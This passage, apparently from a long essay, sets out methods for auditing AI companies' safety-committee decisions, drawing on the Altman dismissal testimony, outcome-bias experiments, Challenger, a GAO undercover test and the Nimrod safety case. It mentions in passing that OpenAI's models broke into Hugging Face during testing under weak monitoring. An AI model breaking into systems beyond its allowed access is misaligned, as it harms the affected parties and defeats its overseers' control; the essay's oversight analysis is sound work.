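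Three insiders support the accusation, but their accounts all appear to rest on one of them, Murati, and her screenshots. Sutskever's memo has a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the DSB is the safety board), but he testified that every screenshot in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon. McCauley confirmed in her own deposition that the incident was one reason for dismissing Altman. Her answer, which Heath quotes, was "Yes, that — that we saw screenshots to that effect," presumably referring to the same screenshots.

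The Journal article is an independent source if Kwon himself told Hagey that he had never exempted the model, but if Hagey took the denial from the screenshots, the article only repeats Murati's evidence.

The screenshots are still valuable. They date from 2023 or earlier, so Murati can't have invented the dispute for a trial in 2026. An auditor would want the full conversations from OpenAI's own systems, because a screenshot leaves out whatever came before and after it. If those conversations include Kwon's own words, the auditor no longer has to rely on Murati's memory of what he said.

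Any message in which Altman asked a lawyer about GPT-4 Turbo would matter even more. If a lawyer told him in writing that the model needed no review, he was repeating real advice, whatever Kwon said later. Finding no such message would count only slightly against Altman, since executives often ask lawyers quick questions in person. OpenAI could withhold the advice as privileged, but a privilege log would still show whether a lawyer gave any before Altman spoke to Murati. The auditor should also ask Kwon, as Sutskever could have done.

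Sutskever had interests on both sides. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. When he testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees, so his admission that he relied on secondhand knowledge could have helped the company. But the admission also made his memo look careless, and it fits what he said about where the screenshots came from, so there is little reason to doubt it.

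### Who knew about the test in India

Campbell testified that GPT-4 was in use in India before the safety board reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). An auditor would ask how she knew, because an employee could have worked on the launch or heard about it months later.

The Journal also reported how the directors found out. In Windows Central's retelling, one director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an article in the New Yorker, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* According to the Indian news site Madhyamam's account of the article, the director was McCauley, and Microsoft had run the test in 2022 through its Bing search engine.

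These accounts agree that Microsoft went ahead without the safety board's approval, but they differ on OpenAI's role. In Zvi's summary of the Journal article, Altman allowed Microsoft to launch the test. In Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, OpenAI had advised against it, Microsoft proceeded anyway, and nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. This conflict may come from the summaries rather than the articles, so an auditor should read both articles before asking anyone to explain it.

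If the conflict is real, the accusation against Altman depends on it, because he can't have concealed a test he didn't know about. But if OpenAI advised against the test, somebody there knew that Microsoft was considering it. The auditor should find that advice, see who received copies, and look for the first message in which someone told Altman the test was running. If he got it before the board meeting, he has to explain why he said nothing. If he got it afterwards, McCauley may have known before he did.

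McCauley's testimony doesn't help much in establishing when Altman learned of the unreviewed test in India. In the part of her deposition that Heath quotes, a lawyer asked whether the directors had dismissed Altman partly because he hadn't told them about the test, and she answered "Yes." She added no facts to those in the question, and her answer is good evidence of what the directors believed in November 2023, but not of what Altman knew a year earlier. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports Toner's testimony that she was used to the board not being informed about things. That makes it more plausible that Altman would have kept quiet about the test, but it doesn't show that he knew about it in time.

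Microsoft ran the India test, so it probably has the best records of it. Its logs should show when the first users got answers from GPT-4, and its emails should show who decided not to wait for the safety board. Lopatto noticed that whenever Microsoft's lawyers questioned a witness at the trial, they asked for confirmation that Microsoft hadn't been there. That is a fair point about arguments among OpenAI's directors, but it doesn't apply to the India test.

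### Which features the safety board had approved

Farrow also wrote that in late 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety panel had approved features in a forthcoming model. Toner asked for the documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's article, reports that Altman spoke of three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4 and that Toner later learned the safety board had approved only one.

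In this case Toner, a director, asked for the documents, which Sutskever didn't do. If the papers she received still exist, they are better evidence than anyone's memory of the episode.

They would answer only half the question, though, because an auditor also has to establish what Altman told the directors. A listener could easily confuse "the safety board has approved these" with "the safety board is fine with these" when recalling the meeting, though only the first claims a formal decision. Altman may also have been repeating what a colleague had told him. The minutes, the slides and any notes from the meeting might show which of these happened.

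The dates of approval also matter. If the safety board approved the other two features a week after the directors met, Altman spoke too soon. If it had already approved them orally and nobody wrote it down, he was right and the file was incomplete. Lopatto reported Toner's testimony that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner wasn't describing its record-keeping, but a panel that improvises its tests may also keep careless records.

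The factor of 9 assumed that a committee fails to record only 10% of the reviews it holds. If a careless panel fails to record 45%, a missing record is only twice as likely when the panel skipped the review as when it held one. The missing record and one independent witness would then put the probability that the review was skipped at 60%, down from 87%. So before relying on the missing approvals, an auditor should check how many of its other decisions the safety board recorded that autumn.

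It is also hard to tell how many sources there are. The Journal and the New Yorker may both have got the story from Toner, or from people she told. Tech Brew reports that the New Yorker article draws on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei had left OpenAI before late 2022, so his notes can't confirm this episode. Farrow and Marantz also interviewed more than 100 people, some of whom may have been at the meeting. McCauley again answered "yes" to a lawyer's description, this time with the words "that was a factor".

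IBTimes UK adds that Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events in the New Yorker article, without specifying which. Not recalling this one would be believable after more than three years, but it wouldn't be a denial. The auditor should ask him for his own account of the meeting before showing him the minutes and the papers Toner received.

### What the September 2026 emails prove

Some later evidence about OpenAI is much stronger but covers a narrower question. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The employees were worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to DT Next's version of the story, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

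The reporters saw the messages, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory to establish that staff gave a warning and executives answered it. Because the messages predate the break-in, hindsight can't have affected their wording.

The rest of the story needs more checking. The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards, which an auditor could check against the monitoring system's change history. Two employees also said that staff had been raising such concerns for months. They may be the same two who sent the emails, in which case both claims come from the same two people. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognizes "a need to move faster" on security.

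The emails don't show what any safety committee knew. According to employees, Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. A warning could have reached executives like them without reaching the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but the SAG could also have heard the same concern from someone else.

To find out, the auditor would compare the emails' recipients with the SAG's members at the time, search the group's papers and chat channels for the warning, and check whether the tests informed a decision brought to the group. If a member received the emails, the auditor should ask whether that member told the others. If no member did, the executives who replied should explain why they kept the warning from the group.

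## Judging the reasoning without hindsight

Even after an auditor has established what a committee knew and who objected, knowing how the release turned out makes it hard to judge the decision fairly. Hindsight bias affects auditors as well as witnesses. Auditors are also prone to outcome bias, rating a decision as worse because it ended badly, even when they know exactly what the odds were.

### The outcome bias experiments

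In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the odds behind each decision, so hindsight about the odds could not explain the results. In one experiment, 20 students rated the thinking behind medical decisions from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven also rated decisions higher when the outcome was good.

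Another experiment used gambles, so nobody could suspect the decision maker of having extra information. A man chooses between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from -30 to 30, people rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and -6.5 if he lost. They rated the choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An auditor might similarly think less of a committee that delayed a model if a competitor then released a similar one without trouble.

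In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case online with 692 people, who each saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Only 44 people said outcomes shouldn't count, and they showed the bias too, with averages of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. The replication used a single scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it can't show whether success raises ratings more than failure lowers them.

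Telling auditors to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough. Having them write out the committee's reasons before they rate the decision may help. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which drawing attention to people's intentions reduced the bias.

Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey point out that if an evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect a bad decision. A break-in is a good reason to open an audit and to search harder for missing warnings. But the more completely the auditor reconstructs what the committee knew, the less the break-in should affect the verdict.

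### Two readings of the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. On a call the evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. The forecast was much colder. NASA managers attacked the argument, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. One of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company reversed its advice.

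In its 1986 report, the presidential commission that investigated the accident called the decision flawed. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objections. The commission also criticized NASA for repeatedly waiving a launch restriction it had imposed because of the O-rings.

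The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the documents from before the accident and reached a different conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule, and the waivers looked like proof until she read NASA's procedures and found that waivers were a formal part of them. Engineers at both organizations had examined O-ring damage after earlier flights and accepted it as a tolerable risk, and over time they accepted more of it. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, people applied their usual standard on the evening before the launch, which required numbers, and the engineers' case about temperature did not meet it.

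The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers because they had the power to do so, and only managers took part in the final vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so the danger was visible without hindsight. Vaughan's method also carries a risk for auditors. People who have become used to a danger will write about it calmly, and an auditor who reads enough of their documents may come to think that no other decision was possible.

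One fault in the reasoning is visible whichever reading is right. That evening, the participants compared the temperatures of the flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear pattern, since there had been damage at both 53°F and 75°F. The commission added the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, but only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above did. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is:

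7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300. The figure somewhat overstates the case, because the commission chose where to divide the flights after seeing the data. But anyone on the call could have made the comparison, and an auditor could have criticized its absence even if Challenger had landed safely.

### A panel that does not know the outcome

The most direct way to remove hindsight is to have people who don't know what happened make the decision again:

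1. Collect the papers that members had when they decided, in the versions they had, including any slides and messages. Leave out everything later.
2. Remove names, dates and other details that would identify the model.
3. Recruit people with similar expertise, and mix the file with others, including some from releases that went well.
4. Have each person decide alone and write down the main risks, their probabilities and any questions they would have asked. Then let the panel discuss the case.
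5. Ask whether anyone recognized the model, and set those answers aside.
6. Compare the panel's reasons and questions with the committee's, as well as its verdict.

This method takes 18 days of scarce expert time if six specialists work for three days each, plus the time to prepare the files, and the company has to trust all six with sensitive documents. It may be impossible to use for a famous case. Few AI safety experts could read the papers behind the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in without recognizing them, and none can forget what the field learned from the break-in. Panelists also don't hear what members said aloud, and they have no launch date to meet.

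A small panel's verdict can also mislead by chance. If experts in general were evenly divided on a release, at least five members of a six-person panel would still reject it about 11% of the time.

Agreement between the panel and the committee doesn't prove good reasoning either, since both can make the same mistake. In the 1980s, Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin turned the Challenger data into a business school exercise called Carter Racing. Students decide whether to enter a car race on a cold day after a series of engine failures. Most choose to race, and few ask for the temperatures at the races without failures. A blind panel can show that the committee's mistake was common, which helps decide how much to blame its members, but the mistake may still need fixing.

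### Decisions that ended well, and decisions still to come

Baron and Hershey remark that people seldom set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. As a result, investigators can mistake a company's normal practice for the cause of an accident. Suppose an auditor finds that a committee had only two hours to read the papers for a release that went wrong. If it also had two hours for eight of the nine releases that went well, the short deadline is still a fault, but it doesn't explain why this release went wrong and those eight didn't.

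The auditor should therefore examine at least as many decisions that ended well as ended badly, matched by period and type of risk, and if possible rate each decision before looking up its outcome. The sample should include delays as well as approvals. Not For Private Gain describes two formal requests for delay by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which an auditor could compare with approvals. Including good outcomes at least doubles the work, and staff may resent an inquiry into a success. It is also hard to know when a release has ended well, because a flaw may take a year to cause harm.

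When an auditor observes a live meeting, nobody in the room knows the outcome. The auditor reads the papers beforehand, notes the questions they raise, and records during the meeting who asks each question and what answer is given. The auditor then writes an assessment the same day and deposits it with someone outside the company, so that nobody can adjust it later.

Observation takes months because important decisions are infrequent, and members who are wary of the auditor may settle a decision before the meeting. Charnock and colleagues list unannounced assessments as an option. These would make it harder to rehearse a meeting, but they wouldn't make it harder to hold the real discussion elsewhere.

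An observer may also see a committee approve something dangerous. Staying silent to protect the audit would be hard to defend, but speaking up would change the decision being studied. The contract should specify in advance how the observer should respond. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and to a government body if other safeguards fail.

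### The undercover test of 2009

Investigators can also avoid hindsight by creating the flaw themselves. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three institutional review boards, which approve research on people, in this way. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the GAO invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk", and the study plan was vague about important details.

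| | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the study | Approved it unanimously after minor edits | Sent extensive comments; the GAO withdrew | Sent extensive comments; the GAO withdrew. A member said the board had voted unanimously to reject it |
| Example of what it asked for | A consent form that a fifth grader could read | Results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned | The diagram for recording surgical incisions |
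| Opinion | "probably very safe" | "awful" | "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |
| Forged license and résumé | Not questioned | Not questioned | Not questioned |

The GAO told Board 1 that the FDA had already cleared the device. The board's minutes show that it accepted this as a reason to skip any further risk assessment, although a search of the FDA's online database would have turned up no such clearance. The board also never saw the animal studies.

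ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* names Board 1 as Coast IRB, a company in Colorado. Coast complained that government agents had sent it false credentials and data, according to Medical Device Daily, but later admitted, "We were mistaken." The complaint is fair about the forged license, which all three boards missed. But it doesn't excuse approving a device without evidence that it was safe, because the other two boards noticed that this evidence was missing.

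The GAO chose three boards with light paperwork requirements, so the test can't show how many boards would fail. It does show that the same file can get opposite verdicts, and that a unanimous vote recorded in proper minutes may rest on a claim nobody checked. In The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, research ethics scholar Adil Shamoo said the investigation was "absolutely" a positive step. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the GAO was still calling for an examination of how effective these boards are.

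### Planting a flaw at an AI company

An AI safety committee would be harder to fool with an invented model, because its members know what the company is training. The auditor could instead adapt the file of an older model, or write a safety case for a proposed change to an existing one. An attentive member should be able to find the flaw in the papers. For example, the summary might state that monitoring covers all internal use, while an appendix shows that it leaves out agents that run overnight.

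The GAO had the backing of Congress when it deceived the boards without their consent. An auditor working under a contract needs the company's consent, preferably from the board of directors or whichever body oversees the committee. Committee members should also consent, and they can do so without knowing the details by agreeing at the start of the year that a few of their cases will be tests. The warning may make them read more carefully for a while, so the results could make them look more careful than they usually are.

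The deception needs limits. Someone with the power to stop a release must know about the test, and the auditor should reveal the test as soon as the committee has decided. The archived papers need a permanent label so that no later auditor or court mistakes them for real evidence. The company should also promise not to punish committee members for missing the flaw.

A more serious danger is that members will dismiss a real alarm as one of the auditor's tests. To avoid this, the auditor should plant only false reassurance, never a false alarm, and tell the members this rule. They will then know that any alarming test result that reaches them is real.

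A single test proves little, because a committee that catches only half of all such flaws has a 50% chance of passing it. Its chance of passing four in a row is only about 6%. Four fake cases a year would take up a lot of a busy committee's time. If that is too much, or if the members won't accept deception, the auditor can run an open exercise with a flawed file. This shows whether members can find the flaw when they are looking for it, but not whether they normally look.

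### Signs of poor reasoning

Some faults in a decision don't depend on how it turned out, so an auditor can look for them in any file, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The company moved a threshold after results arrived | Version history of the threshold, set beside the dates of the tests | Somebody had shown before the tests that the old threshold measured the wrong thing |
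| Somebody closed an objection without answering it | Comments on drafts, later versions, the objector's own account | The two people settled it in conversation |
| The papers contain only evidence for one side | A list of every test the company ran, compared with the tests in the papers | The missing tests were faulty, and staff recorded why at the time |
| Somebody drafted the conclusion first | The first version of the recommendation, compared with the date of the last important result | Staff had also drafted a recommendation against release |

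Changing a threshold is not suspicious in itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were theoretical. That is a good reason for a rewrite. An auditor would still check which models had test results waiting at the time, and whether any would have failed under the old wording but passed under the new.

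Companies can also loosen a vague threshold without editing it, by interpreting it more generously. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Numbers would make such shifts easier to detect, though a company could still choose an easier test. For qualitative thresholds, the auditor can compare how the committee applied them to successive models.

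Early drafts of the conclusion are also common, because writing has to start before the last test finishes. The auditor should look at whether and how the draft changed when an unwelcome result came in. If the drafters added the result to an appendix and left the argument unchanged, the auditor should ask them what result would have changed it.

### How the Nimrod safety case won approval

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. The plane exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its most relevant finding for AI companies is that three organizations had helped to produce or approve a safety case for the plane.

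BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. A Ministry of Defence project team managed the work and finished it, and QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. The process took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

According to the review's summary, reposted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that probably destroyed the plane was among them. At meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete. The project team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. The project team later classified the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

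Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Few of the people who flew and maintained the planes knew that the safety case existed. Those who worked on it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the document as paperwork. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave lists the "normalisation of deviance" among the parallels between the loss of the Nimrod and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

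Haddon-Cave knew about the crash when he judged the safety case, so his conclusion that a careful safety case would have prevented the crash deserves some caution. But the open hazards and unread reports were already faults at sign-off, whether or not the plane later caught fire. BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures and apologized in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

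### Checking an AI company's safety case

OpenAI now wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that it is hard to make these as rigorous as aviation safety cases, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. An AI committee may also have only a week to review a model that nobody fully understands. The Nimrod case shows that people can approve a safety case nobody has properly examined, even when they have years to do the work and the aircraft is familiar.

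Haddon-Cave also complained that audits of safety cases tend to check the process rather than the substance. An auditor who confirmed that the Nimrod safety case had an author, an independent adviser and the right signatures would have found little wrong. An auditor of an AI safety case should start by counting the hazards still open in the approved version and asking who accepted each one and why. If somebody reclassified a hazard as tolerable shortly before approval, the file should contain new evidence that justifies the change.

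The auditor can then ask each person who approved the case to name a claim they checked and explain how. A member who relied on the outside reviewer should say so, and the auditor should ask the reviewer the same question. In the Nimrod safety case, the adviser's signature provided no check, although it probably reassured everyone else.

The engineers who run the monitoring systems and respond to alerts should also read the case, because they know where practice differs from it. The auditor can ask them which claims in the case they would not endorse.

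Finally, the auditor should look for the AI version of "safe anyway", such as the argument that a new model is safe because the previous one caused no serious harm. That record is some evidence if the two models are similar and staff would have noticed any harm, but it is much weaker if the new model can do things the old one couldn't, which is usually the reason for releasing it. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for what could go wrong instead of trying to prove that nothing would. An auditor can apply the same idea by asking the committee for the strongest argument against release that it considered and the page where the safety case answers it.

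## Reporting what was found and what could not be seen

Most readers of an audit report will never see the committee's minutes or meet its members. If the auditor writes only that the committee ignored a warning, readers can't tell whether the evidence is an email, three people's memories or the account of one former employee with a grudge. The auditor therefore has to give the basis for every finding.

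### Four grades of finding

Four grades cover most cases. The sample findings below concern an invented company whose safety panel approved a model for internal use.

| Grade | What it requires | Sample finding |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | A contemporaneous record that shows the fact directly and has passed the auditor's tests | "The panel received the final test report at 12:04 p.m. on March 4 and recommended approval at 2:50 p.m. The email log and the version history of the recommendation show these times." |
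| Corroborated recollection | At least two people with firsthand knowledge who did not get it from each other, or one such person and a record that supports part of the account | "Two members recalled, in separate interviews and before seeing any documents, that the chair cut short the discussion of monitoring. The minutes do not mention the discussion." |
| Single recollection | One person with firsthand knowledge | "One person involved in the release recalled telling the chair that the cyberattack tests were too easy. The chair does not remember this, and the auditors found no message about it." |
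| Not determinable | A search that did not settle the question | "The auditors could not determine whether the launch date influenced the panel. No record gives it as a reason. The company withheld four emails from that week as privileged, and these might settle the question." |

Each grade applies to a single claim. The sentence "The chair ignored the engineer's warning" contains at least three claims: that the engineer sent a warning, that the chair read it, and that the chair did nothing about it. If the first is documented but the second is not determinable, a report that grades the whole sentence as documented is misleading.

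The number of people who believe a claim doesn't determine its grade. Several insiders repeated the accusation about OpenAI's legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, but it seems to rest on Mira Murati's account alone. An auditor would have to grade it as a single recollection unless the full messages prove it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, and it cites accounting standards as precedent. But under those standards, an auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, and does not assume that the missing figures are bad. It is fairer to a committee to report the refusal, name the question it left open and grade that question as not determinable.

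### Assurance levels

Readers also need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. An audit at a high level can still find that a company's safeguards are poor. This table adapts their levels to release decisions and includes their very uncertain cost estimates.

| Level | Work and cost | What an auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
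|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000; policies, organization charts, a few interviews about who reports to whom | "The company describes a release review, and we saw no glaring gap in it" | Practice may differ from the documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, $1 million or more; decision records, release checklists, interviews across teams | "The company followed its release review for this model" | Decisions outside the sample; long-running concealment |
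| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year; any decision, internal safety messages, major decisions as they happen | "The company follows its review for all major releases, including internal ones" | Collusion or very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year; several independent teams, unannounced inspections | "The company followed its review, and we would have noticed an attempt to deceive us" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

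An audit of deliberations needs at least AAL-2, because at AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

The top assurance levels are designed largely to catch hidden training runs and altered models. Tamper-evident logs could prove when an executive approved a release, but not what persuaded the executive. Even at AAL-4, auditors may therefore be unable to determine the real reasons for a decision.

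Conclusions about how a panel works, unlike those about past events, can also become outdated. For example, the statement "the panel reviews every release" may become false when the company appoints a new chair. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a conclusion holds and to withdraw the conclusion when those conditions change.

### What METR and Apollo may publish

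METR and Apollo Research, the outside evaluators with the best-known terms, have agreed to different publication rules. NDTV reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarizes a TechCrunch story, lists categories of information that are off limits to METR's team, such as legally privileged material. Zvi quotes Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

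| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | METR needs no approval | Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess |
| Redactions | Only in the set categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what is under it | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
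| Conversations with staff | No separate rule in the published accounts | Apollo can use them only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently |

Other evaluators have less freedom. Those in Anthropic's lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, and Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### How an attestation rule affects a finding about motives

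An attestation is a company's formal statement that a fact is true, which the auditor may then cite. Apollo is studying models, not committees, but the same rule in an audit of deliberations would make it very hard to publish a committee's reasons for a decision.

Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that a safety panel approved a model because an executive had promised it to a customer by Friday. To attest to this, the company would have to declare formally that a sales promise had decided a safety question. Its lawyers would almost certainly advise against that, especially if a state was already suing the company over safety. The company may also not know whether the engineer's account is true. The panel's members know best, and they would be certifying their own motives.

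The auditor could look for independent evidence of the claim. An email might show the promise and a calendar might show the meeting, but together they prove only which came first. A second engineer's matching account may not help, because it also comes from a conversation with an employee. Under a strict reading of the rule, the auditor could publish a passing remark from an email but not the matching recollections of five people.

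If the company declines to attest, Apollo's terms would allow the auditor to say so. Readers who see "The company declined to attest to a statement about why the panel approved the model" will know that something is missing, but they may assume the worst, which is unfair to the panel if the engineer was wrong. The company will also learn from the request that somebody talked, and if only three people knew about the promise, it may work out who.

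The auditor can get further by asking the company to attest to facts and leaving out motives. It is also safer to send the request in a batch with questions that come from documents, so that it doesn't point to one person. The published finding might then be:

"When the panel approved the model on March 4, it knew that an executive had promised the model to a customer for March 6. The auditors could not determine whether the promise influenced the panel."

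This is weaker than what the engineer said, but readers can draw their own conclusions from it.

The rule has some merit. An engineer may be repeating gossip, and an attestation can be better evidence than a memory because California and Illinois both penalize misleading statements about compliance with a safety framework. The rule could even strengthen a report on a question like whether the panel met before the launch.

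### The companies' reasons

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

Anthropic also makes a safety argument for redaction. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, defended its heavy redactions to a METR report in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what was speeding up Anthropic's research "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

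In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the public needs the evidence as well as an evaluator's verdict. An evaluator can't rely on established rules as a financial auditor does, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for training methods but much weaker for deliberations. A competitor can't build a better model by learning that a panel had three hours to read its papers, or that the chair never answered an objection. Minutes sometimes contain dangerous details, such as an unfixed weakness in the safeguards, but the company can black out the weakness and leave the argument about it readable.

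### METR's November reports

On November 5, 2026, METR published two reports on Anthropic that show what readers lose when a company withholds most of the evidence. One estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and held about 15 interviews. It sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

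In the public version, METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. Readers can examine one basis for this estimate, a benchmark index that rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's admission that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

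For this project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It has narrower redaction rights over the work of METR's embedded team, which McCandlish described as separate. The November redactions therefore don't show how the embedded team's newer terms will work in practice.

The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is closer to an audit of a company's reasoning because METR could compare the public document with the private one. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2.

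METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence accurately described its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to 2, which an outsider with only the public report could not have known.

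An auditor who must accept redactions can still assess them. In a March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) used four criteria: what the company redacted, whether its stated reasons were convincing, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redactions were material. METR also tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. An audit of deliberations should do the same, because readers have less reason to trust a finding described as "documented" when they can't see the evidence.

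### WilmerHale's inquiry into Altman's dismissal

After Altman returned to OpenAI in November 2023, the company's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety. WilmerHale reportedly delivered its findings only in oral briefings and never wrote a full report.

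Tasha McCauley, a former director, later testified about the Deployment Safety Board. Her testimony doesn't necessarily contradict the summary of WilmerHale's review, since the directors may have cared more about Altman's honesty than about the risk from any one model. A written report would show whether WilmerHale had read the safety board's files, whether it had asked OpenAI's top lawyer what he told Altman, and how it separated worries about honesty from worries about safety.

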